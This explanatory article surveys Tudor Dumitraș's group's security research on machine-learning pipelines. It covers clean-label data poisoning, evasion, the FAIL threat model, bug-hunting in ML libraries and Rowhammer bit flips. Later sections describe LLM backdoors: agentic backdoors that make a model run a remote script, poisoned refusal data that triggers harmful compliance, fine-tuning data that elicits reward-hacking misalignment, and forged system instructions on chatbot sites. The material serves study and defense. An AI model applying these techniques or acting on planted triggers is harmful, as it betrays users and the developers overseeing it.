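# Tudor Dumitraș's research on securing the whole machine-learning pipeline

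## Dumitraș's argument for realistic attackers at every stage

Tudor Dumitraș is a computer-security researcher and a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Maryland. Much of his work concerns attacks on machine learning, software that learns to make decisions from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most research on such attacks has concentrated on altered inputs, such as a photograph of a dog rotated so that the model (the trained program) mistakes it for a cat. Dumitraș and three of his doctoral students, Octavian Suciu, Yiğitcan Kaya and Sanghyun Hong, have studied other ways to attack models, through tampered training data, bugs in the software around a model, faults in memory chips, and the techniques engineers use to make models smaller and faster.

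These papers argue that an attacker can strike at any stage of the machine-learning pipeline, from collecting data and training a model to compressing it, loading it on hardware and running it. They also argue that judging how dangerous an attack is requires saying what a realistic attacker would know and could change. Treating these two ideas as a single program is an interpretation of Dumitraș's papers and interviews, not a position he published.

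### Field data at Symantec

Dumitraș came to machine learning from the study of ordinary cyberattacks. After a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, he spent two and a half years at Symantec Research Labs, the research arm of the antivirus company, where he built the Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment (WINE), a platform that let academics work with data from the computers of Symantec's customers. *Toward a Standard Benchmark for Computer Security Research* (Dumitras and Shou, 2011) explained why the field needed it. Researchers would test a method on some collection of malware (malicious software), mention the collection in one publication and then forget it, so nobody else could check the result. Synthetic data did not solve the problem, because an intrusion detector's false alarm rate depends on the ordinary traffic around the attack, and synthetic traffic may look little like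 a customer's.

WINE made possible Dumitraș's most cited paper, a measurement of zero-day attacks. These exploit a software flaw before anyone has publicly disclosed it, so no patch exists and antivirus signatures do not detect the attack. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) started from flaws that had since become public, looked up which malicious files exploited each one, and searched for those files in old records of what 11 million computers had downloaded. If a file appeared in the records before the flaw's disclosure date, it had been used in a zero-day attack. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, and for 11 of them nobody had previously known of the zero-day attacks.

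Dumitraș reports in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* that the attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, with a median of eight months. He treats these durations as lower bounds because they are measured from when a file first appears in Symantec's data. Each year, the method also missed about eight zero-day flaws that Symantec's own analysts had reported, including flaws that attackers exploited through the web or through files that were not programs.

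On his University of Maryland page, Dumitraș says he aims to build defenses "grounded in a rigorous understanding of real-world adversaries". He has also kept up his ties with industry. According to USENIX, he was program chair of the security conference RAID in 2022 and helped introduce its award for the best practical paper.

### Attacks on a malware detector

A company that sells a malware detector, for example, gathers known programs, both malicious and harmless, and labels each one with the help of analysts or other antivirus engines. It turns each program into features, which are measurable facts such as the system functions the program calls or the files it creates, and trains a model on them. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers it stores in memory and uses to score new programs. The company may then compress the model before installing it on customers' computers. Outsiders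 can reach part of this process because the sample programs often come from public repositories.

Suppose a criminal has written a program that the detector catches. She can try an evasion attack, which leaves the trained model unchanged and alters the program until the model labels it harmless.

Evasion works only for an attacker who controls the file. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who wants a detector to block a competitor's harmless app. She cannot edit the app, so she has to change the detector. One way is a poisoning attack, in which she tampers with the training data so that the resulting model makes the error she wants. She might, for instance, plant specially built programs where the company that makes the detector collects its samples. But she cannot choose how the company's engineers label those programs. Poisoning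 under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning. Earlier research on targeted attacks had often avoided the difficulty by assuming that the attacker controlled the labels.

Either attacker's options depend on what she knows. With white-box access she knows the model fully, and with black-box access she knows little or nothing about its internals. Suciu and colleagues object that an attacker's knowledge of a commercial detector may fit neither category. The detector's architecture can be public while its training data is private, and it can use both features that anyone could guess, such as system calls, and secret ones, such as a reputation score for each file.

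An attacker in that position trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the target model, on whatever data and features she can get. She prepares the attack on the surrogate and hopes it also works on the real target. How well it does so is called its transferability. Researchers had often tested this by giving the surrogate a different learning algorithm from the target, but security companies often protect themselves by hiding features. A malware author might therefore learn little about her chances from a high transfer rate in the literature.

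The group's remedy was FAIL, a scheme for describing an attacker's knowledge and powers. In a companion position paper, which Kaya summarises on his website, Dumitraș, Kaya, Mărginean and Suciu compared machine learning unfavourably with cryptography and network security, where a system's specification must define the adversary precisely. This definition, called a threat model, states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The four argued that without one, people test a new defence against one particular attack algorithm and learn little about the general class of attackers.

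A memory fault in the machine running the detector can corrupt a parameter, and the detector will then make mistakes on files that nobody has altered. In *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective* (2021), Hong complained that most earlier work treated neural networks, the layered models behind much of modern machine learning, as an "isolated mathematical concept". In a talk that year, *A Sound Mind in a Vulnerable Body*, he proposed looking at machine learning as a computational tool running on hardware that an attacker can disturb or spy on. Dumitraș's interest was wider. TechTalks reported in *Machine learning security needs new perspectives and incentives* (2021) that he and his colleagues wanted to find every attack vector an adversary might use.

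The students divided this territory roughly by stage:

- **Suciu** led the poisoning work. dblp's *BibTeX records*, part of a computer-science bibliography, give the title of his 2021 Maryland dissertation as *Data-Driven Techniques For Vulnerability Assessments*. He is a co-author of a 2026 Google publication on Google Research's *Mihai Christodorescu* page, though that alone does not establish where he works.
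- **Hong** led the work on hardware attacks and on compressed models. He defended the dissertation with the complaint about mathematical concepts in July 2021 and is now an assistant professor at Oregon State University.
- **Kaya** led the work on networks that stop computing early, and shared first authorship with Hong on the attack that slows them down. His dissertation was *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*. Kaya's CV, in a version from 2025, has him as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Santa Barbara, since October 2023.

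### The same detector on customers' computers

The group's clearest evidence that realistic conditions change the results also comes from malware detection. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested behavioural detectors in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. Dumitraș is the last of the eight authors, who presented the work at a conference in 2025. A behavioural detector judges a program by its trace, a log of the program's actions as it runs. Researchers normally collect traces in a sandbox, a controlled environment for running suspicious programs, and test the detector on more sandbox traces. On a customer's computer, which the industry calls an endpoint, running every new program in a sandbox first would take too long, so the detector has to work from the trace on that computer.

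The team used about a million traces that an antivirus vendor had recorded on Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs, none of which the vendor's earlier checks could classify. The team measured the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of malware a detector catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags one harmless program in a hundred. Random guessing would score 1%.

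Detectors that had trained on sandbox traces caught about 95% of the malware in the usual sandbox test. On endpoint traces they caught about 17%. Training on endpoint traces instead brought the figure up to about 49%. (Kaya, in *Research Statement*, rounds the last two to 20% and 50%.)

Some of this drop comes from harder test cases rather than from sandboxes. A behavioural detector runs last, after signatures and simpler file checks have handled the easy cases, so it receives mostly hard ones. When the team adjusted the mix of test programs to reflect this, the score of sandbox-trained detectors fell from 95% to about 60%.

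The rest has more to do with how programs behave. Related programs leave very similar traces in a sandbox, while a single program can act differently from one customer's computer to the next. A good deal of malware also stops running when it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short trace, so the model learns to treat short traces as a sign of malware. That rule works in the laboratory but is useless on endpoints, where the correlation disappears. The team tried to correct for these problems, partly by training models to give the same verdict on different traces of one program, but gained only a few percentage points, from 17% to 22% and from 49% to 52%.

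These numbers describe only the last stage of an antivirus product, which handles the programs that earlier stages could not classify, so they do not mean that antivirus products miss half or more of all malware. They also come from 2018 data and a test set with only about 400 malicious programs. However, the detection rates are inflated in one respect, because the team had too little endpoint malware for a separate validation set and chose its best models by their scores on the test set. When it chose by sandbox score instead, as a company without endpoint data would have to, one design's detection rate fell from 17% to 11%.

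Nobody in this experiment altered a program to fool a model. Kaya's dissertation, *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, emphasizes that malware authors gain an advantage simply because the detector encounters conditions its training did not prepare it for. This poses a problem for the rest of Dumitraș's research, because if so much malware gets through anyway, a criminal may have little reason to attempt a sophisticated attack on the model.

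### Whether real attackers bother

Many published attacks compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would move the model's output. Computing them directly requires full access to the target model or a surrogate. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritized defenses against the academic attacks. Their work includes three real-world case studies, one of them with 100 "evasive" phishing pages. Fabio Pierazzi, one of the six authors, later worked on the malware study with Kaya and Dumitraș. Another of the six, Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft, had already quantified the gap between research and practice in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021). He counted more than 2,300 papers in six years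 and cited a recent survey in which almost 90% of organizations said they were not equipped to protect their models.

Kaya said much the same about his own field in 2021. "We don't know if any real-world attacker is interested in using adversarial examples," he told TechTalks, referring to inputs altered to fool a model. He thought researchers were treating security as an academic problem, and he blamed the incentives. In his view, reviewers look for good scores on standard benchmarks, so researchers aim for those, and authors who admit that a method will never be used risk rejection. He wanted researchers to study these systems' actual adversaries and try to break their own designs before publishing. He said even one paragraph on a method's possible risks would help engineers who use it.

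The criticism also applies to his own group. When developing its slowdown attack, the group first assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model and unlimited computing power.

Later papers still repeat the objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detectors, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that no concrete evidence shows a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. That statement dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence about what has happened since. It is also unclear how much protection detectors gain when attackers lack gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the same objection and assumes that an attacker without gradients would run a similar search, trying random changes and keeping the best. This assumption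 is plausible, but it is not based on observations of attackers.

Some real cases exist, and they are crude. O'Reilly's *You created a machine learning application. Now make sure it's secure* recounts how users of Tay, an experimental Microsoft chatbot, fed it racist messages until it produced its own. This fits Apruzzese's position, because the users computed nothing, and also Dumitraș's, because they attacked through the data Tay was learning from.

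A newer study by Kaya and his Santa Barbara colleagues, due to appear at a 2026 conference, examined 17 chatbot plugins on more than 10,000 public websites. Kaya reports that eight of the plugins, used on 8,000 of the sites, let a visitor forge the conversation record, including fake system instructions. This made attacks three to eight times more effective at getting the chatbot to misbehave. The weakness was in ordinary web code around the model. The study measured how many sites were exposed, but it does not show that criminals had used the flaw.

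That result also bears on a different criticism of academic work, which Dumitraș shares. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger pipelines.

It is harder to say how much the lack of observed attacks should count. In the zero-day study, no one knew that 11 of the 18 flaws had been under attack until Bilge and Dumitraș searched years of old download records. Attacks on models could be similarly hard to see, since a company whose detector misses a file may not be able to tell a crafted evasion from an ordinary mistake. This is a reason to be careful about arguing from the absence of observed attacks, but it isn't evidence that such attacks are taking place.

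The group's better reply is the order of its experiments. It first tests an attacker with full knowledge, who should do at least as much damage with a given method as one who knows less. This sets an upper bound, so if the damage is small, the method is not worth worrying about. The group then tests attackers who know less. In the slowdown experiments, an attacker with full knowledge eliminated nearly all the network's intended computational savings, and one with only a surrogate model still caused slowdowns of 20–50%, Kaya told TechTalks. Suciu and colleagues likewise found an earlier evasion attack less effective once they limited the attacker's knowledge and control in more realistic ways.

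However, the bound covers only the method tested. Someone may devise a stronger attack, and the malware study shows that a detector can perform very badly even without one.

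## Poisoned training data and the FAIL model of the attacker

FAIL is a checklist of four things that can limit an attacker. The letters stand for the features she knows, the algorithm she knows, the instances (training examples) she has, and her leverage, meaning the features she is able to change. Suciu and colleagues attach questions to each one, to guide experiments that simulate weaker attackers:

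- **Features:** Which features could stay secret? Could an attacker find out their exact values?
- **Algorithm:** Does she know the type of model, the way the company trains it, or its parameters?
- **Instances:** Does she have all of the training data or only some, and is it enough to build a good surrogate?
- **Leverage:** Which features can she change, and what else changes when she does?

An attacker may know that a system uses a particular feature, such as a public severity score, but be unable to change it. When the group reviewed published attacks with this distinction in mind, it found three evasion attacks on images that required the attacker to be able to change any pixel, although the papers never listed this as an assumption.

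### Attackers who see only part of the picture

The group first tested FAIL on an older evasion attack, which alters an image of a handwritten digit until a neural network reads it as a different digit. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded 80% of the time. The group then hid the outer pixels from the attacker, so she had to train her surrogate model and prepare her attacks on cropped digits. An attacker who didn't know how wide a self-driving car's camera view is would face a similar problem. In two versions of this test, her attacks fooled the surrogate 67% and 86% of the time, but fooled the real model only 3% and 7% of the time.

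The paper describes the two versions as hiding 32% and 62% of the features, but those are probably the shares that remained visible. The digit images are 28 pixels square, and cropping a frame of six or three pixels leaves about 33% or 62% of the image. The attack also did better in the 62% version, which fits this reading.

Other limits also reduced the attacker's success. With 70% of the training data, she fooled the surrogate 93% of the time but the real model only 18% of the time. When she could change only the central 18% of the image, her success rate fell to 4%. With 62% of the image under her control, she did as well as the all-knowing attacker.

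These results contradict an earlier study, which reported success rates above 80% for attackers without access to the model. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how that study built the surrogate's training data, which made the surrogate more similar to the target. The low figures therefore apply to attackers who cannot build such a similar surrogate, and an attacker who can send the target many queries may do much better.

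### The StingRay attack

StingRay is the group's clean-label poisoning attack. Suppose a criminal wants her malicious app to get past an Android malware detector. She takes harmless apps that resemble hers and adds a few of her app's features to each, such as a permission to read the phone's contacts. The altered apps are still harmless, so they should still be labeled harmless. But different apps carry different features of hers, and a detector that trains on enough of them learns to associate the full set of features with harmless software.

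She tries out each altered app on her surrogate first and discards any that damages its accuracy too much. She keeps going until the surrogate mislabels her target or she reaches her limit on poison examples. Before releasing anything, she also checks the combined damage using the performance drop ratio:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\text{performance of the poisoned model}}{\text{performance of the original model}}$$

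A ratio of 1 means no loss, and 0.97 means the model has lost 3% of its original performance. If the ratio is too low, the attacker abandons the attack because the company might notice.

The plan depends on the altered apps keeping their harmless labels, so the group built real app files and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Of the 11,847 files made from apps that VirusTotal still rated harmless, 89% were rated harmless too.

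The group then gave an all-knowing attacker four systems to poison:

| System | Successful attacks | Average number of poison examples | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 70% | 16 | 0.97 |
| Android malware detection | 50% | 77 | 0.99 |
| Exploit prediction | 6% | 7 | 1.00 |
| Data breach prediction | 34% | 18 | 0.98 |

The exploit predictor uses tweets and public databases to predict which software flaws someone will write an exploit for. An attacker can post misleading tweets about a flaw, but she can't edit the databases or add flaws to them. If the training data contains few flaws similar to her target, she has to poison many dissimilar ones, and she reaches her limit of 20 before the prediction changes. Leverage matters just as much for the breach predictor, which estimates whether an organization will suffer a data breach. The attack's 34% success rate against this predictor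 is the average of two scenarios. She succeeded 5% of the time in the one where she had little leverage, and 63% of the time in the other.

Keeping features secret protected the malware detector well. An attacker who knew 60% of its features succeeded in 12% of cases instead of 50%, and one who knew 20% succeeded in 3%. Secrecy protected the image classifier much less: attackers who saw only the middle of each picture still succeeded 63% and 71% of the time.

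The image attack sometimes worked better with less leverage. An attacker who could alter 75% of each image succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the all-knowing attacker. Suciu and colleagues suggest that smaller changes made the poison images less conspicuous. The gap could also be chance, since each test had only 100 targets and the group reports that its software introduced some randomness. Still, a more powerful attacker need not succeed more often with StingRay, because it follows a fixed recipe and does not search for the best use of the extra pixels. This weakens the group's case for treating the all-knowing attacker as the worst case.

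### Three defenses against StingRay

The first defense, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), trains models with and without each suspicious example and rejects the examples that hurt performance. The second, written by the group, is a targeted version of RONI that measures only an example's effect on the target. It works only if the defender already knows which case the model got wrong. The third, Micromodels, trains small models on data from different time periods and uses their votes to identify suspicious examples.

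None of these defenses could run on the image classifier. Both forms of RONI would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold, and Micromodels needed reliable dates, which the images lacked. On the malware detector, RONI often timed out. It undid none of the 97 successful attacks on which it finished, and the targeted version undid 15%. Micromodels rejected the entire training set.

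The targeted version did better on the exploit predictor, correcting 40% of the attacks, but the model kept only 67% of its original performance. Micromodels had the best result of all on the breach predictor, correcting 55% of attacks at a PDR of 0.91. That predictor relies on records over time, which suits a defense that splits data by date.

RONI can miss StingRay's examples because each one does little harm by itself. A defender can lower the threshold to catch more of them, but this also discards more legitimate data, and the attacker can respond with examples that each do even less harm.

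### Poison Frogs and its critics

The 70% success rate on images relied on the generous assumption that StingRay's poison would make up at least 12.5% of every batch, the small group of examples a neural network processes at each training step. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, called this assumption possibly unrealistic. Suciu and Dumitraș, who had helped develop StingRay, are two of that paper's seven authors.

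Poison Frogs makes a poison image $p$ from a target image $t$ and a base image $b$, for example an airplane and a frog:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\|x-b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's internal description of an image, taken just before its final layer. The first term brings the poison's description closer to the airplane's. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the frog's, so that a person will label the poison a frog. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. A network trained to classify this image as a frog may then classify the airplane as a frog too.

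The attack worked best on transfer learning, where a developer retrains only the last layer of an existing network for a new task. The attacker knew the network but not the new training data, which is plausible because many developers reuse public networks. In 1,099 trials on telling dogs from fish, a single poison image caused the intended error every time, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this perfect success rate would not hold in general, because the retrained layer had more adjustable parameters (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could memorize every image, including the poison.

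Retraining the whole network made the attack harder. The earlier layers adjusted to the poison image and moved its internal description back among those of the frogs, while the airplane's stayed where it was. To prevent this, the team blended a faint copy of the target into about 50 different poison images. That raised success to about 60% in a test of getting the network to classify a bird as a dog.

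In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) then tested how well such attacks survive ordinary changes to the setup. They were also at Maryland, and one of them, Tom Goldstein, had co-written Poison Frogs. In their version of one Poison Frogs experiment, the attack succeeded 92% of the time. When the victim used data augmentation, the routine practice of training on flipped and cropped copies of images, success fell to 51%. Flipping the target image at test time reduced it to 7%, a serious problem for an attacker who wants to hide a physical object from a camera. Some of the supposedly clean poison images were also visibly altered, and the paper includes one in which a cat is no longer recognizable.

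On their standard benchmark, which limits how much a poison image may differ from the original, Poison Frogs succeeded 22% of the time in transfer learning when the attacker knew the network. This fell to 7% on networks she had not seen and to 1.33% on networks trained from scratch. On a second dataset, it succeeded 49% of the time when she knew the network but only 2% when she did not. Clean-label poisoning can still work on this benchmark, since a newer attack called Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time against networks trained from scratch on the first dataset. The comparison covered six attacks and did not include StingRay.

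The drop on unfamiliar networks is an example of the transferability problem. FAIL describes what the attacker lacks when she builds her surrogate, but it doesn't explain why some attacks transfer anyway. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) studied both evasion and poisoning and found two main factors in the models themselves, the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the surrogate. The two accounts are compatible. A designer can use FAIL to identify features to keep secret or put out of an attacker's reach, and the 2019 findings also give her a reason to make the model itself less vulnerable.

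### Defenses that don't look for one particular attack

Dumitraș's group tried a more general approach in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020). During training, gradients determine how far and in which direction the model's parameters move at each step. The group found that gradients from poisoned data are larger than those from clean data and point in different directions, so limiting the gradients should weaken many kinds of poisoning without anyone having to find the poisoned examples.

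The group tested gradient shaping with DP-SGD, a training method designed for privacy that caps each example's gradient and adds random noise. DP-SGD reduced the accuracy lost to attacks on the whole model and weakened targeted attacks that used one poison example. Attackers who used several examples could still succeed, but with more difficulty. The group considers gradient shaping promising but says that no generic poisoning defense exists yet.

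Such a defense is difficult partly because unusual examples are often legitimate. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, including Kaya and Dumitraș, 2025; first presented at a 2024 conference) examines methods meant to help a model perform well on minority groups. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains a model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and repeats them more often in a second round of training. These are supposed to come from underrepresented groups, but poison examples are also hard to learn. The method picked out at least 98% of the poison examples, a slightly higher share than it did of the real minority examples.

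In the worst case, this raised an attack's success rate from 0.3% to 97.7%. The model in that case had to tell blond from non-blond people in photographs, and the attacker had planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker had mislabelled her examples, so this was not clean-label poisoning. On a smaller set of bird photographs, the success rate of the same kind of attack rose from 0.5% to 20%, while that of a clean-label attack rose only from 13% to 20%.

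Conversely, a defense that removes outliers from the training data deleted minority examples along with the poison. Accuracy on the worst-served group in the face data was 41%, compared with 55% when the team prevented those deletions. Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem.

### Language models

Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, so a poisoner has no separate labeling step to get around. Kaya, though not Dumitraș, co-authored *PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025), which imagines a copyright holder who wants to falsely accuse a company of training on her work. She cuts a passage from it into overlapping fragments of a few words and asks another language model to write an innocent-looking paragraph around each one. A model that trains on enough of these paragraphs can reproduce the full passage.

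The team tested this on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. When the poison made up 2% of about 40,000 short samples, the model reproduced the passage about as closely as if it had trained on 30 exact copies. The passages were only 32 words long. The main measure took the closest match among 10,000 attempts, but the average over all attempts led to the same conclusion. Statistical tests for whether a text was in the training data also tended to indicate that the passage was, which would support the false accusation.

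A filter for unnatural text could not separate the poison from clean samples, and a training method designed to prevent memorization did not stop the attack. The team's defense, ParrotTrap, flags samples that share many short phrases with other samples. Against the stronger versions of the attack, it removed over 85% of the poison and less than 20% of the clean data. An attacker who paraphrased the fragments would probably get past it.

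Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses so much text that poisoning even 2% of it would be a huge undertaking, but an attacker may need far less. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the poisoned share at 0.00016% of the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already warned that percentages were a poor measure of an attacker's budget, after finding that poisoning the same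 percentage of image datasets of different sizes could give very different results.

Anthropic notes that these were simple backdoors that triggered low-stakes behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more dangerous one, in models that can run commands on a computer. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), the researchers hid the poison in ordinary-looking documents such as programmers' notes on code changes. It taught the model to respond to any file path containing "anthropic" with a command that runs a remote script. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and did all later training on clean data. The backdoor survived, but it barely showed until the later training taught the model the format in which it would receive tasks.

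The attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. However, the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, so the average rate for a single run could be as low as about 8%. The poisoned share was also about 600 times larger than the one The Decoder reported, so the result does not show that 250 documents could do the same.

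Later stages of training can also be poisoned. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examined the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Adding a trigger phrase to 2% of these examples and replacing their refusals with harmful answers made the model comply over 90% of the time when the trigger appeared. The attacker must be able to write the model's training answers, which requires much more control than posting documents on the web.

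In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made the poison more effective. In one, they fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all of which came with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The model gave misaligned responses to that instruction about 7% of the time, much like a model that had not been fine-tuned. When they mixed in clean examples without the instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16%.

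Their explanation is that a model trained only on the poison cannot separate the trigger from the task. Adding clean examples exposes it to the task without the trigger, so it learns to link the bad behavior to the trigger. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, so it is unclear how often this would happen in practice. If it does, inspecting a dataset before combining it with others could miss the danger, much as RONI missed StingRay's poison by testing each example separately.

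## Software bugs, flipped memory bits and leaked computations

An attacker who cannot reach the training data can still attack the software and hardware that run the model. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), including Suciu and Dumitraș, looked for software bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered files and recording which ones crash it. Ordinary fuzzing misses bugs that make a model give a wrong answer without crashing the program, so the team added code to OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library, that crashed the program whenever it failed to find a face in a photograph.

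After altering one portrait 10.1 million times, the fuzzer produced a valid image file that Google Photos displayed clearly but OpenCV rendered incorrectly, so OpenCV found no face. This kind of evasion requires no knowledge of the model, because the fault is in the code that reads the image.

The team found seven bugs in OpenCV, the malware-grouping tool Malheur, the Python library scikit-learn, and libarchive, which Malheur uses to open compressed files. One corrupted archive could overwrite Malheur's data about other people's files, although the demonstration ran with a standard memory protection turned off. Three bugs received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because they let an attacker crash a program or run their own code. The bugs that only skewed a model's output received no entries, and maintainers marked many of them "WONTFIX".

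### Why one bit can ruin a network

In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo, Kaya, Dumitraș and a colleague studied what happens when the software works correctly but a parameter changes in memory. Earlier research had suggested that neural networks tolerate such errors well. In one study, random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%.

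The damage depends on which bit changes. Networks usually store each parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. A computer stores 0.15625, for example, as 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping one of the lower digit bits changes this value by less than 0.00001. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent:

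$$1.25 \times 2^{-3} \;\rightarrow\; 1.25 \times 2^{125}$$

The new value is about 5 × 10³⁷. When the network multiplies an input by it, the product swamps everything else the layer computes.

Hong and colleagues measured the harm as the relative accuracy drop:

$$\text{RAD} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The team called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one particular bit in it reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. For a model with 80% accuracy, that means a fall to below 72%.

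They tested 19 image-recognition networks. In eight small ones that read handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. Doing the same for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so for the larger networks they tested only exponent bits and used a tenth of the test images. For the five largest, which sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

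In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of parameters were vulnerable. All 19 had at least one parameter in which flipping a single bit could reduce the network's accuracy by more than 90%.

The share of vulnerable parameters is close to half because most of these networks use an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero between layers. A parameter that becomes hugely negative therefore often has no effect. When the team switched one network to a function that lets negative values through, 99% of its parameters became vulnerable.

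In the five networks where the team compared flip directions, only flips from 0 to 1 caused serious damage. Typical parameters are small, so their top exponent bit is 0, and a flip from 1 to 0 in another exponent bit only makes a small number smaller. Doubling the width of the layers barely changed the share of vulnerable parameters.

A single bit flip could also make a network misclassify one chosen image while its overall accuracy fell by less than 5%, though this worked with fewer of the network's parameters.

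### Rowhammer without aiming

An attacker could flip these bits with Rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it regularly. Repeatedly accessing one row of cells disturbs the neighboring rows, and some of their cells can change value before the next refresh. A program can therefore alter data it has no permission to write.

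Hong and colleagues considered an attacker who rents space on the same cloud machine as the victim's model. If she can choose which bit to flip, she must first find a suitable weak spot in the memory chip. In the team's simulation, this took between 4 and 4,679 attempts, or about one second to 15 minutes.

They also tested an attacker who knows nothing about the model and cannot choose which bits to flip. They simulated these random flips in the memory of a program running VGG16, using 12 memory-chip setups with 25 runs on each and up to 300 attempts per run. On average, the attacker reduced accuracy by more than 10% in 15.6 of the 25 runs. She succeeded in 24 runs on the most fault-prone chip but in only one on the least fault-prone, where a single flip removed over 99.9% of the model's accuracy. The program crashed in only six of the 300 runs, probably because most of its memory held the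 model's parameters.

The main limitation is that the team simulated the Rowhammer attacks, using a published database of faults in the 12 chips. They had first tried the steps on a physical machine, but decided that results from their own chips would be hard to generalize. The simulation also assumed that every flip landed in the victim program's memory. The success rates are therefore better evidence of how fragile a network is once an attacker can reach it than of how often a real cloud customer could reach it.

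### Capping the damage

One defense is to limit the values that pass between layers, so that one enormous number cannot swamp the rest. The team tried a fixed limit of 6 and a limit based on the highest value each layer produced in normal use:

| Network | Limit | Vulnerable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None | 47.3% | 56.5% |
| AlexNet | 6 | 2.8% | 39.8% |
| AlexNet | Set for each layer | 5.3% | 56.5% |
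| VGG16 | None | 41.1% | 64.3% |
| VGG16 | 6 | 11.7% | 38.6% |
| VGG16 | Set for each layer | 12.1% | 64.3% |

The fixed limit reduced accuracy because it also cut off legitimate values. Setting a limit for each layer avoided this loss and gave nearly as much protection. Neither version requires retraining, but both leave millions of vulnerable parameters in a network the size of VGG16.

Another option is quantization, which here means storing each parameter as an 8-bit whole number. Such a number has no exponent, so flipping one bit can change it by at most 128 steps. In one small digit-reading network, this reduced the share of vulnerable parameters from 49% to zero. Hong and colleagues worried about the resources needed to train large networks this way. But in *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) converted four ImageNet networks to 8 bits without retraining and lost less than half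 a percentage point of accuracy.

### The limits of 8-bit storage

Rakin and colleagues showed that an attacker could ruin an 8-bit network by flipping several well-chosen bits. Their method uses gradients to find the most promising bit in each layer, tries each one, keeps the flip that does the most harm, and then repeats the search. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. A hundred random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The attacker needs the network's parameters and a small batch of images, but not the training data.

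Rakin and colleagues simulated their bit flips. *DeepHammer* (2020) describes a Rowhammer attack of this kind that flipped the chosen bits on real machines in minutes. The attacker had to be precise, because extra flips reduced the damage.

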